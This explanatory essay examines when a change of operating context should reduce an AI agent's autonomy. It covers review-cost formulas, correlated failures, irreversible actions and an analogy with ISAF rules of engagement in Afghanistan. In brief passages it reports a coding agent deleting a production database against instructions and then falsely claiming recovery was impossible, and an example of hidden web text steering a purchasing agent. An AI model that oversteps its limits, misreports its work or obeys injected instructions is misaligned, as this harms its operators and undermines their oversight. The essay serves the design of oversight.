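# When a change of context should reduce the autonomy of AI systems already in use

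## What does it mean to grant a system autonomy, and what counts as a change of context?

Organisations that use AI systems have to decide which actions those systems may take without approval. They decide with a particular setting in mind, including the work the system will do, the people a mistake would harm, and the staff available to notice it. The setting can then change while the permission stays the same. Armed forces have faced this problem with soldiers and weapons, and companies and public bodies now face it with software.

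In an invented case, a hosting company runs an AI agent, a program built around an AI model that can act through software tools as well as produce text. The agent monitors a group of servers and may restart any that stops responding, at any hour, without a person's approval. Managers agreed to this because the servers held marketing websites, and a needless restart would take a client's site offline for four minutes at most. A year later, the same servers run a hospital's patient records system. The agent is unchanged and as accurate as before, but a needless restart could now prevent a doctor from seeing a patient's drug allergies for those four minutes, so the old permission may no longer be defensible.

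### Autonomy as a permission

Autonomy is the range of actions a system may take without a person approving each one. People grant autonomy, whereas capability is what the system is able to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can choose how much an agent does alone without changing its capabilities or surroundings. A program that can only do sums but runs all day with nobody watching has far more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step. Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The last column below applies their levels to the invented server agent.

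| Level | User's role | What the agent does | The server agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans and decides | Lists unhealthy servers when an engineer asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any point | Looks into one fault while the engineer handles another |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Drafts a repair plan and asks which clients come first |
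| 4 | Approver | Acts alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | Restarts web servers, but asks before it restarts a database |
| 5 | Observer | Acts alone throughout; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | Restarts whatever it judges necessary |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. Deployers can now set the level more finely. A deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use and decides what it may do, as distinct from the developer that built it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build such systems, describes autonomy as a setting in the software around the model that can be adjusted for each task and each tool. For example, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in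 practice* explains that users of Claude models can let the agent read a calendar freely but require consent before it sends an invitation. A single product can therefore span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market, puts ordinary chat at level 1 and the "deep research" mode of the same kind of product anywhere from 3 to 5. This means a deployer can often withdraw one permission and leave the others in place.

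Oversight is people's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what a system does in time to affect the outcome. It commonly takes the form of either approval before action or supervision with veto. Under approval before action, which engineers often call "human in the loop", the system may not act until a person consents. Under supervision with veto, or "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when the person is asleep or busy, because a system that needs approval must wait for a response, while one subject only to veto can act without it.

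Approving each action becomes impractical as agents take on longer chains of steps, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves deployers to choose the mix of approval and monitoring that suits their operations. Individual users are already making that choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets both trends as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more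 correction, and code is unusually easy to check. In either case, individual users gradually gave the agent more autonomy by changing a setting.

Autonomy can also grow without a change of setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when people approve an agent's actions as a formality, its real autonomy is higher than the policy states.

The idea that autonomy should vary with the situation predates these products. By the late 1990s, researchers on robots and software agents were studying it under the name "adjustable autonomy". *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) defines this as entities varying their own autonomy and passing control of a decision to someone else, usually a human, in key situations. The researchers tried it on their own colleagues at the University of Southern California, with software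 assistants that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and put people forward as speakers. In an early version, each assistant learned from its user's past answers when to ask, and acted alone if no reply came within five minutes. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

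Scerri and colleagues replaced the single hand-over with a planned sequence. The assistant might ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting to buy time, ask again, and only then decide. To compare sequences they calculated expected utility. Leaving postponements aside, it comes to

EU = ∫ P(t) · [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

where P(t) is the probability density of a decision arriving at time t, EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision made then by whoever holds control, and W(t) is the cost to the group of having waited that long. Asking a person pays when the better judgement is worth more than the delay. Assistants built on this reasoning ran around the clock for months and made thousands of such choices sensibly.

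A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024), 50 people sorted deliveries in a simulated office alongside an AI agent, and teams scored best when the agent adjusted its autonomy to the situation instead of keeping it fixed. The simulation was a computer game, and the rules for adjusting autonomy were written for that game, so the result is modest evidence about other settings.

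In both studies, the designers decided in advance which results counted as good or bad. An agent with that information can hand over control when a particular decision is hard. But if its servers start serving a hospital, it will not hand over control for that reason unless somebody tells it that a bad result would now do more harm.

### Ways a context can shift

A system's operating context is the conditions in which it acts: its task, surroundings, users, connected tools, the people it could harm, laws and opponents. A context shift is a change in those conditions that undermines the reasons for granting the system autonomy, whether or not the system itself has changed.

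The hospital contract both raises the stakes and exposes new people to harm. The context may also change because the task grows, as when managers who have come to trust the restarts let the agent delete old files as well, or because a new tool lets the agent do more. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's autonomy, each valid only for a stated set of capabilities and a stated environment. Connecting a tool that can alter a database could invalidate the certificate, and so could moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to apply again, with a quicker procedure for small updates.

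A change of context may introduce adversaries. An agent that reads only its owner's files faces little danger from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will process. The danger becomes real once the agent is connected to an inbox that strangers can write to.

Moving a system to a new setting can change which law applies to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warned in a working paper that autonomous weapons aimed at people might move from war into policing. Human rights law allows force in policing only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably breach it.

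The context also includes the people who supervise the system. If the hosting company's night engineer leaves and nobody takes over the shift, the veto still formally exists, but nobody is on duty to use it.

Many changes are harmless. Moving the agent to a new data centre, for example, may leave every reason for allowing the restarts intact. To tell which changes matter, a deployer has to know what the reasons were, so safety engineers write them down. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the usual practice, which is to document an argument that the system is safe and tie it to an "operational design domain", a description of the system and the environment for which the argument holds. Outside that domain, nobody may assume that the guarantees still apply. A team that switched on automatic approval because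 the prompts were annoying has no such document to consult.

### Model changes and distribution shift

A change of model is different from a change of context. Suppose the hosting company replaces the agent's model with a newer version while the servers still hold marketing websites. The company can test whether the new version restarts servers as reliably as the old one, and may well want to reduce the agent's autonomy until it has done so. But the same tests would not detect a change of context. The agent would have scored the same on the day the hospital contract began as it had the day before.

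Distribution shift is easier to mistake for a context shift, because both terms describe a world that has changed. It is a statistical change in which the inputs a system receives in use follow a different distribution from the inputs in its training or testing. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. This is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), stays the same. The pixels that show a pedestrian are different at night, but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

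Inputs can change in this way without doing damage. *WATCH* (2025), which proposes a method for monitoring AI systems in use, tests a model on data from a survey of medical spending. The model gave a range for each prediction, and at least 90% of the ranges were supposed to contain the true figure. After the inputs shifted, the ranges still met that target, and under the standard method they contained the true figure more often than before. The standard monitor still raised alarms. A deployer that cut the model's autonomy in response would have lost some of the model's usefulness without gaining any safety.

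In the hospital case, by contrast, the agent receives processor load, memory use and error messages, which may look the same whether the disks hold advertising or drug charts. A monitor that compares today's inputs with last year's would then detect no change.

Some monitors flag only harmful changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful when it degrades the model's performance too far below its normal level. This deals with the false alarms but does not help the hospital, where the agent makes as many mistakes as before but each one now does more harm. No such monitor will register that until a person changes the figure for how much harm a mistake does.

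### Rules of engagement as a comparison

Armed forces have long delegated dangerous authority and then taken some of it back. They do this mainly through rules of engagement, which are a military authority's orders on when, where and how its forces may use force. Within those rules, a commander may issue a tactical directive, which gives guidance on how to use the permitted force. Commanders in Afghanistan tightened their tactical directives after reviews of civilian casualties.

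Military rules of engagement closely resemble software permissions in some respects. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide written for any nation's forces, explains that a higher commander can "retain" a rule. Troops then need that commander's positive approval before using it, either for one case or for a stated period, area or mission. Lower commanders may narrow the authority they receive but never widen it.

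Armed forces also differ on whether commanders may take actions that the rules do not mention. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, describes a system in which a commander in the field may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it. Under the opposite default, adopted by Cole and colleagues, commanders must assume that they have no authority for an unmentioned action beyond self-defence. If the same default applied to an AI agent, the agent would not be able to use a newly connected tool until someone authorised it.

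Revising the rules during operations is routine. Cole and colleagues want commanders to reassess them continually as missions develop and the enemy's methods change. According to the US chapter, when the rules change, staff can print soldiers' pocket cards in a new colour and destroy the old ones, or date every card.

The law of armed conflict sets the outer limit on military uses of AI, and three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks at combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. According to the ICRC, these principles apply to any military use of AI, as they do to any other means of warfare. Whether an attack complies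 with them depends on who and what is near the target at the time, so an attack that is lawful in an empty desert may be unlawful in a market. In a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) therefore calls for a treaty that would limit where, for how long and in what situations forces may use these weapons, and confine the weapons to places without civilians.

Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law. Cole and colleagues note that some states accept less incidental harm to civilians than the law would allow. A commander can therefore tighten the rules without conceding that anyone broke the law under the old ones. The same is true of a company that reduces an agent's autonomy before any regulator asks it to.

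The comparison with soldiers is limited because they don't work from written rules alone. A soldier in a crisis has no time to read the pocket card and has to rely on principles absorbed in training. The US chapter recommends practising this in staged encounters, in which role players at a checkpoint might move from insults to spitting to an attack with a knife. Soldiers also learn what their commander is trying to achieve, and can apply that intent in situations the rules don't cover. AI agents now do some of this. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when a task is ambiguous, and found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Software is easier to govern in that a changed setting can take effect at once, with no old cards to collect. An agent also has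 no equivalent of the right of unit self-defence, which US rules never take away from a commander, so a deployer can withdraw all of the agent's authority.

Soldiers are also answerable for what they do. Ney (2020), then general counsel of the US Defense Department, reminded service members that they must refuse clearly illegal orders and report possible violations. A soldier who receives such an order is a check on the person who gave it, and can be punished for carrying it out. An AI agent may decline an instruction, but no court can try it. If the server agent cuts off access to the hospital's records, the people who left its permission in place must answer for it.

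## Why can the same autonomy be acceptable in one context and not in another?

The hosting company's managers let their agent restart servers unasked because a mistake cost little and a night shift of approvers would have cost a lot. Their reasoning has a general form:

1. A deployer may let a system act without approval only if the harm that approval would prevent is worth less than the approval would cost.
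2. The harm prevented depends on how often the system errs, how much damage an error does, and how many errors a reviewer would catch. The cost depends on the reviewer's time and on what happens while the system waits.
3. Each of these quantities depends partly on the operating context.
4. A change of context can therefore reverse the comparison while the system stays the same.
5. Once the comparison has reversed, the earlier decision to grant autonomy is no reason to keep it.

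The first step is the most open to dispute, since it assumes that savings can make up for harm. An organisation can ignore the last step, obvious as it sounds, by never reassessing the system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from four other countries, describes an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

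Engineers call this problem function allocation, the choice of which parts of a job to give to a machine and which to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used an expected-value calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The calculation depends on how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, how serious the consequences of each mistake are, and how common failures are.

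Some invented figures show how the frequency of failures can change whether a person or a machine is the better choice. Suppose a person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings, while a machine misses 1% and raises a false alarm on 5%. A miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm $100. If one reading in 10,000 is a real failure, the person's mistakes cost about $1.10 per reading and the machine's about $5. If one reading in 100 is a real failure, the person's cost about $11 and the machine's about $6. The machine is the better choice in the second case, even though neither's error rates have changed.

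### The review formula

A similar calculation tells a deployer when to require approval before an action. Without review, an action that has a chance p of being wrong, and would then cause a loss L, carries an expected loss of p × L. A reviewer who catches a share c of the errors prevents p × c × L of that loss. If r is the cost of the review and d the cost of the delay, review pays when

p × c × L > r + d

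A context shift can move any of the five terms.

| Term | Meaning | A shift that moves it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an action is wrong | Strangers can now send the agent messages with hidden instructions |
| L | Loss if it is wrong | The servers hold patient records instead of advertising |
| c | Share of errors a reviewer catches | The engineer who knew the system leaves |
| r | Cost of a review | The work now needs a specialist to check it |
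| d | Cost of delay | Customers now wait on each decision |

A rise in p or L strengthens the case for review. A fall in c, or a rise in r or d, weakens that case but does not make acting without review safer.

### A coding agent moves to a live service

Suppose a software company lets a coding agent change the structure of a database. The agent gets one change in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each review costs $5 in engineer time. Nobody is waiting for the changes, so delay does no harm. In a test environment, a bad change costs $200 because the company has to rebuild the test copy. Review therefore saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × $200, or $0.16 per change, which is much less than the $5 it costs.

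The company then connects the same agent to the live database, where a bad change interrupts the service for paying customers and costs $50,000. Review now saves $40 per action on average and still costs $5. It is worth its cost whenever a bad change would cost more than $5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = $6,250, so it is well worth having on the live database, although it was wasteful before the move.

This holds only while the reviewers catch enough of the errors. Suppose the queue grows until they are overloaded and catch just 10%. Review then prevents $5 of expected loss per action and leaves $45, but it also costs $5, so the company is no better off than if the agent had acted alone.

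The company then has to ask whether the agent should make the change at all, which depends on what the change is worth. If each change is worth $30, the expected results are as follows.

| Context | Agent acts alone | Agent acts with approval | Agent does not act | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | $29.80 | $24.96 | $0 | Act alone |
| Live service, attentive reviewers | −$20 | $15 | $0 | Act with approval |
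| Live service, overloaded reviewers | −$20 | −$20 | $0 | Do not act |

If the agent does not act, an engineer may make the change by hand, or the change may wait until the reviewers catch up. The zero is correct only if waiting does no harm.

Designers already build all three outcomes into agents. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that first blocks any action on a list of dangerous ones, then allows any action on a second list, and sends the rest to a person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a website whose agent can propose changes but cannot write to the production database or publish a page.

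The quality of review can matter more than the quality of the agent. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated whether companies' AI agents would meet reliability targets if people handled the cases the agents passed to them. If people got 80% of those cases right, 318 of 496 combinations would qualify. At 85%, with the same agent results, 472 would. Both percentages were assumptions, so the calculation shows how much reviewers' accuracy matters, but not how accurate reviewers are in any real office.

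A small change in c can also move a deployer from one outcome to another. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The worker's expected benefit changes linearly with the share of work handed over, so the best share is almost always all or nothing. Two workers who differ very slightly in their ability to catch errors can therefore behave quite differently.

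The worker in this model also bears only part of the loss. In one example, the worker loses 6 units and the institution loses 12 when a task fails, so the worker may rationally skip a check that the institution would want. A deployer can similarly underestimate L by counting only its own losses, as the hosting company would if it counted the refunds it owes the hospital but not the harm to patients.

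### Harm that savings cannot offset

The formula treats a dollar of harm and a dollar of saved reviewer time as equal. On that basis, a benefits office could let an agent wrongly cut off a few claimants as long as it saved enough on staff. Many people would reject this however large the savings, because the claimants would bear the harm while someone else benefited.

Putting some actions outside the calculation is more workable than setting L very high for such harms. An L high enough to outweigh any saving would rule out every action with even a tiny chance of causing the harm, and hospitals could not operate on that principle. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead minimises cost subject to a legal constraint. Certain actions, including decisions with legal effect on a person under EU data protection law, require human review whatever it costs, and the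 deployer weighs costs only for the rest. Similarly, under the law of armed conflict, no military advantage can justify a deliberate attack on civilians.

### Irreversible actions

If someone can undo an action, the loss L is limited to the effort and expense of undoing it plus any harm done in the meantime. A reviewer can also check the action later, without keeping anyone waiting. If nobody can undo it, only a check beforehand helps, and a supervisor with a veto has to use it before the action happens. The deployer can also learn from reversible mistakes how often the agent errs, without suffering losses the deployer can't bear.

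Recent guidance therefore sets a separate rule for irreversible actions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as deleting a database. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent ask a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the action would cost more than a set limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an agent that is 99.9% sure it should delete a file would still have to ask.

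Such a rule need not create many requests. When Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure is approximate because a Claude model classified each action in isolation. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so the share of irreversible actions may be higher in other work.

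Whether an action is reversible also depends on the context. Deleting a table is a nuisance in a test copy but permanent in a live system without backups. A deployer also cannot leave it to the agent to judge which actions are reversible. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts how in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

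### When the error rate is unknown

The worked example assumes that the agent errs as often on the live database as on the test copy, but on the day of the move the company does not know whether this is true. Live data may contain oddities missing from the test copy, and other programs may be changing the database while the agent works.

An agent must complete many actions in the new setting without an error before its record is good evidence of a low error rate. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if an agent has performed n independent actions without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. The company would need about 3,000 faultless changes on the live database to support an error rate of one in 1,000. After 300, the rate could still be one in 100, which would lower the break-even loss from $6,250 to $625.

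Even 3,000 may be too few, because an agent's errors are not independent. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and then misread the result of that edit as well. Yan and colleagues represented this with a Hawkes process, a model in which every past error temporarily raises the rate of new ones. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of an earlier error, and φ is the extra risk from that error, which fades as time passes. They fitted such models to records of coding agents and to a benchmark of multi-step tasks. In both cases, a model that took account of earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that did not. The analysis was exploratory, and the labels for errors in the coding records were provisional. It does suggest that an average p is too low just after a mistake.

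A deployer can treat uncertainty about p as reason enough for review. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring the risk of agents' actions, flags a case for a person when the score is high or when it is uncertain, for instance because the system has few similar cases in memory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Those that follow this advice don't have to estimate p for dangerous actions, but they lose whatever good those actions would have done.

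### Copies that fail together

The formula covers one action at a time, but a deployer may run many copies of the same agent. Suppose 1,000 copies each make one change a day to a different client's live database, with p at one in 1,000 and L at $50,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a day whether the copies fail independently or together. If they fail independently, the company can expect about one failure a day and will probably survive. If they share a flaw and always fail together, the company loses nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 but loses $50 million on the other day, which would probably put it out of business.

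Real systems fall between these extremes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write a missile-launch decision program to a specification from a 1986 experiment. They then ran a million inputs through the 48 programs that passed a screening test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

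Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among larger models and among models from the same company.

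Diversity still helps somewhat. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell by about two-thirds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a larger comparison, in which a majority vote among five models' programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently. A company that uses a second AI system to review the first should therefore expect both to miss some of the same errors, which lowers c.

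A limit on each action does not control the total either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* imagines a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains hidden text telling the agent to ignore a rival, and the agent places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Every order is within its limit, yet together they could come to two million rupees. The textbook adds this kind of spread to its own formula for the cost of autonomy. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the expected cost per action is

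T(a) = r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

where h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, r is again the cost of a review, and β measures how far unreviewed errors spread. With β at zero, the best policy is to review everything or nothing. With β at 1.5, and h at roughly a third of the cost of review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions, even though each one looks too cheap to check. The textbook admits that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment. Its formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it can never show that an agent should not act at all.

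A simpler safeguard is to cap total exposure, the most that could be lost if every copy failed at once before anyone noticed. If the company with 1,000 copies could survive a loss of $5 million, it should let no more than 100 of them make a live change before somebody checks the results, however small p is.

### What restriction costs

Restricting a system can also do harm, because reviewers' attention is limited. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that an engineer who rechecks a reliable module has less time for a fragile one, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent approval requests can make the reviews themselves worse. A company that requires approval for everything after a context shift may therefore lower c for the few actions that matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority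 agents when the queue exceeds it. It also recommends planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewers catch, which would let a deployer measure c.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human code review is no longer worth its cost, because developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, it delays releases, and AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer errors for people to find. This may well be right for low-stakes code. But suppose human reviewers find a serious error that the AI reviewer missed in only one of every 10,000 changes. At $5 a review, finding each such error costs $50,000, so human review is still worthwhile if the error would cost more than that. The argument also depends on AI reviewers catching the errors that AI programmers make, and evidence that AI systems fail in the same ways is a reason not to rely on that.

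People can also be worse at the task than the system they supervise. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that users may introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow. The review formula leaves this out, because it assumes that reviewers only ever remove errors. If they also block a share f of correct actions, and each wrongly blocked action costs K, review pays only when

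p × c × L > r + d + (1 − p) × f × K

On the live database, review by attentive reviewers saves $40 per change. If those reviewers also block 2% of correct changes, and each blocked change is an urgent repair worth $2,000, the wrongful refusals cost about $40 per change. The engineer's time costs another $5, so requiring approval costs about $5 more per change than it saves.

Delay can be even more serious for the crew of an air-defence system such as the American Patriot, who may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. A rule that makes the system wait could lead to the deaths of people it is there to protect. The server agent has a milder version of this problem. The hospital contract raised L, but it may have raised d too, because when a server really has failed, doctors cannot see patients' records until someone approves the restart. If approval takes ten minutes at night and each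 minute without records does $1,000 of harm, waiting costs $10,000 whenever the failure is real. The managers would then do better to leave the permission in place, unless the hospital has a standby server that can take over while the agent waits.

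## What did commanders in Afghanistan change after reviews of civilian casualties?

Commanders in Afghanistan faced the same problem as the hosting company, but their mistakes or delays could kill people. American forces invaded in October 2001 to pursue al-Qaeda and drove the Taliban, who had sheltered the group, from power. The Taliban returned as insurgents who wore no uniform and hid among villagers. They fought the Afghan government and its allies, chiefly the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). Between 2007 and 2010, ISAF's commanders repeatedly tightened the limits on when troops could bomb, shell or shoot, although the law of armed conflict and most of the weapons stayed the same.

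### Early rules and the strikes that followed

President Hamid Karzai began complaining publicly about civilian deaths in 2005. He and Lieutenant General David Barno, the American commander, drew up principles for approving operations, known in military papers as the "Karzai 12" or the "Karzai 15". ISAF issued its first tactical directive in June 2007 and a stricter one in September 2008. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), by the US Joint Staff's lessons-learned office, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, concludes that these early efforts did not stop the most serious incidents.

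The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010) gives the most detailed account of the directives. Sarah Sewall of Harvard and the military analyst Larry Lewis wrote it, and their team interviewed troops across Afghanistan that spring. Officials blacked out many passages in the public copy, but the American magazine *The Nation* quoted several of them. Much of the guidance concerned compounds, the walled groups of buildings in which many Afghan families live.

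| Directive | When troops could use air strikes or artillery |
|---|---|
| June 2007, General McNeill | Against a compound, if it was a source of fire or imminent threat and the commander had no other way to protect the force and accomplish the mission |
| September 2008, General McKiernan | Against a compound, only if there was no other way to protect the force |
| July 2009, General McChrystal | Against a compound, only if troops were under effective fire and had no other way to save lives, such as withdrawing |
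| August 2010, General Petraeus | Against any target, only if the approving commander had determined that no civilians were present, with two exceptions for danger to troops |

In August 2008, fourteen months after the first directive, American and Afghan troops went after a Taliban commander in the village of Azizabad and called in a gunship and an armed drone. United Nations investigators found convincing evidence that about 90 civilians had died, 60 of them children. McKiernan tightened the rule eleven days after the strike, when American officials still admitted to only about five civilian deaths. A later US inquiry raised the figure to more than 30 but judged the force necessary and proportionate.

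The new rule did not prevent a similar disaster eight months later. On the evening of 4 May 2009, after a battle between the Taliban and Afghan forces, American aircraft bombed buildings where families had taken shelter in the village of Granai, in Bala Baluk district. US Central Command estimated that the bombs killed at least 78 Taliban fighters and 26 civilians, and accepted that the civilian toll might be higher. The Afghan Defence Ministry counted at least 140 dead, including 93 children.

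A Pentagon review by Brigadier General Raymond Thomas found fault with how the aircrews had carried out the strikes. One B-1 bomber needed a long approach and had to turn away from its target before dropping its bombs, so the crew lost positive identification, the confirmation that a target is hostile. A 2012 US military handbook on preventing civilian casualties still treated the strikes as lawful because Taliban forces had been in the area, but said the failure to detect the civilians was inconsistent with the American aim of keeping Afghans safe.

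### Lawful strikes that damaged the mission

General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of ISAF in June 2009, had led the special operations units that hunted insurgent leaders in Iraq and had no general reluctance to use force. He issued a new directive at the start of July. ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reproduces the parts that ISAF released. Troops could use air-delivered weapons and indirect fire, such as artillery and mortars, against residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions". Afghan forces were to carry out any entry into an Afghan house. ISAF troops could not enter or fire on a mosque, or any other religious or historical site, except in self-defence.

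Elsewhere too, commanders could still use force to defend their troops if they had no other way to counter a threat. McChrystal also acknowledged that no directive could prescribe the right use of force for every situation, and asked troops to act on the intent of his directive.

The directive mentions legal and moral reasons for sparing civilians, but its main reason is operational. ISAF's task had changed since the invasion. It now had to keep a government in power, which required popular support, and each civilian death made that support harder to win. Officers spoke of "insurgent math", in which a strike that killed five insurgents might create fifteen more. According to the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, most civilian casualties came from engagements that both the law and the rules of engagement permitted. A permitted strike could therefore still help to lose the war. In the review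 formula, commanders had greatly raised their estimate of L, the loss from a mistake, although the rate of mistakes had not changed.

In *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, Kolenda (2016) describes the same change of mind while commanding a task force in eastern Afghanistan in 2007. Kolenda had seen civilian deaths that broke no law as a sad but inevitable part of war. Village elders then explained how the fighting had begun in their district. A local leader, famous for resisting the Soviet army, had at first supported the Americans. After a personal rival fed US forces false information, they hunted the leader, who then started an insurrection.

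The wording of McChrystal's directive was not very new, and one officer told Sewall and Lewis's team that the successive versions were practically the same. The study suggests that McChrystal's emphasis on civilian casualties may have mattered more than the wording. He raised them in daily briefings and questioned subordinates about individual incidents, and they began to do the same with their own units. Air controllers and aircrews took monthly tests on the rules of engagement, based on realistic scenarios. Some pilots asked for the initials of the person on the ground who had identified the target, so that everyone knew who was responsible for that decision. Marines in the south, who had come to rely on air strikes because they were quick and decisive, went back to manoeuvring on foot and using rifles.

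### Evidence that casualties fell

*Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) plots the number of civilians ISAF killed or wounded per combat incident, as a four-week moving average from January 2009 to January 2010. Dividing by combat incidents allows for the rise in fighting that summer. The rate fell from about 0.04 before the directive to about 0.02 afterwards. Felter had led ISAF's counterinsurgency advisory team, so the assessment is partly an insider's.

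The fall began in late May, more than a month before the directive and before McChrystal took command. Felter and Shapiro attribute it to a new emphasis on civilian casualties by ISAF's commander. The use of a four-week average may also have contributed. If the data include the bombing of Granai on 4 May, it would have raised the average for most of the month, and the average would then have fallen even if nobody had changed how they fought.

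In the year after the directive, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28%, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* compared the first half of 2010 with the first half of 2009, since fighting varies with the season, and found that civilian casualties from air operations fell by about 50%. Casualties from strikes by fixed-wing aircraft fell by 73%. Those from helicopter strikes fell by only 30%, mainly because one attack on three vehicles in Uruzgan killed 23 civilians.

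The same study found no clear fall in total civilian casualties caused by international forces between the start of 2009 and mid-2010. Shootings by ground troops had increased, especially at checkpoints, and offset the fall in casualties from air operations. ISAF was growing and fighting more, so casualties did fall relative to troop numbers and the amount of combat. The 28% figure includes civilian casualties caused by Afghan forces, which may partly explain why it looks more favourable.

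Civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by a further 41% from 2010 to 2012, according to an article by General David Petraeus and Kolenda that the ICRC reproduces. By 2012, the United Nations was also reporting less ground fighting and fewer NATO air strikes. Commanders may have called for fewer strikes because they were being more careful, or because they had fewer occasions to do so.

These before-and-after comparisons cannot show how many casualties the directives prevented. The directives applied across ISAF, so there were no similar units without them to compare. A new commander, a new strategy and tens of thousands of extra troops arrived within months of one another, and these changes could also have affected casualties. The military had reliable casualty figures only from 2009, so earlier years are a poor baseline.

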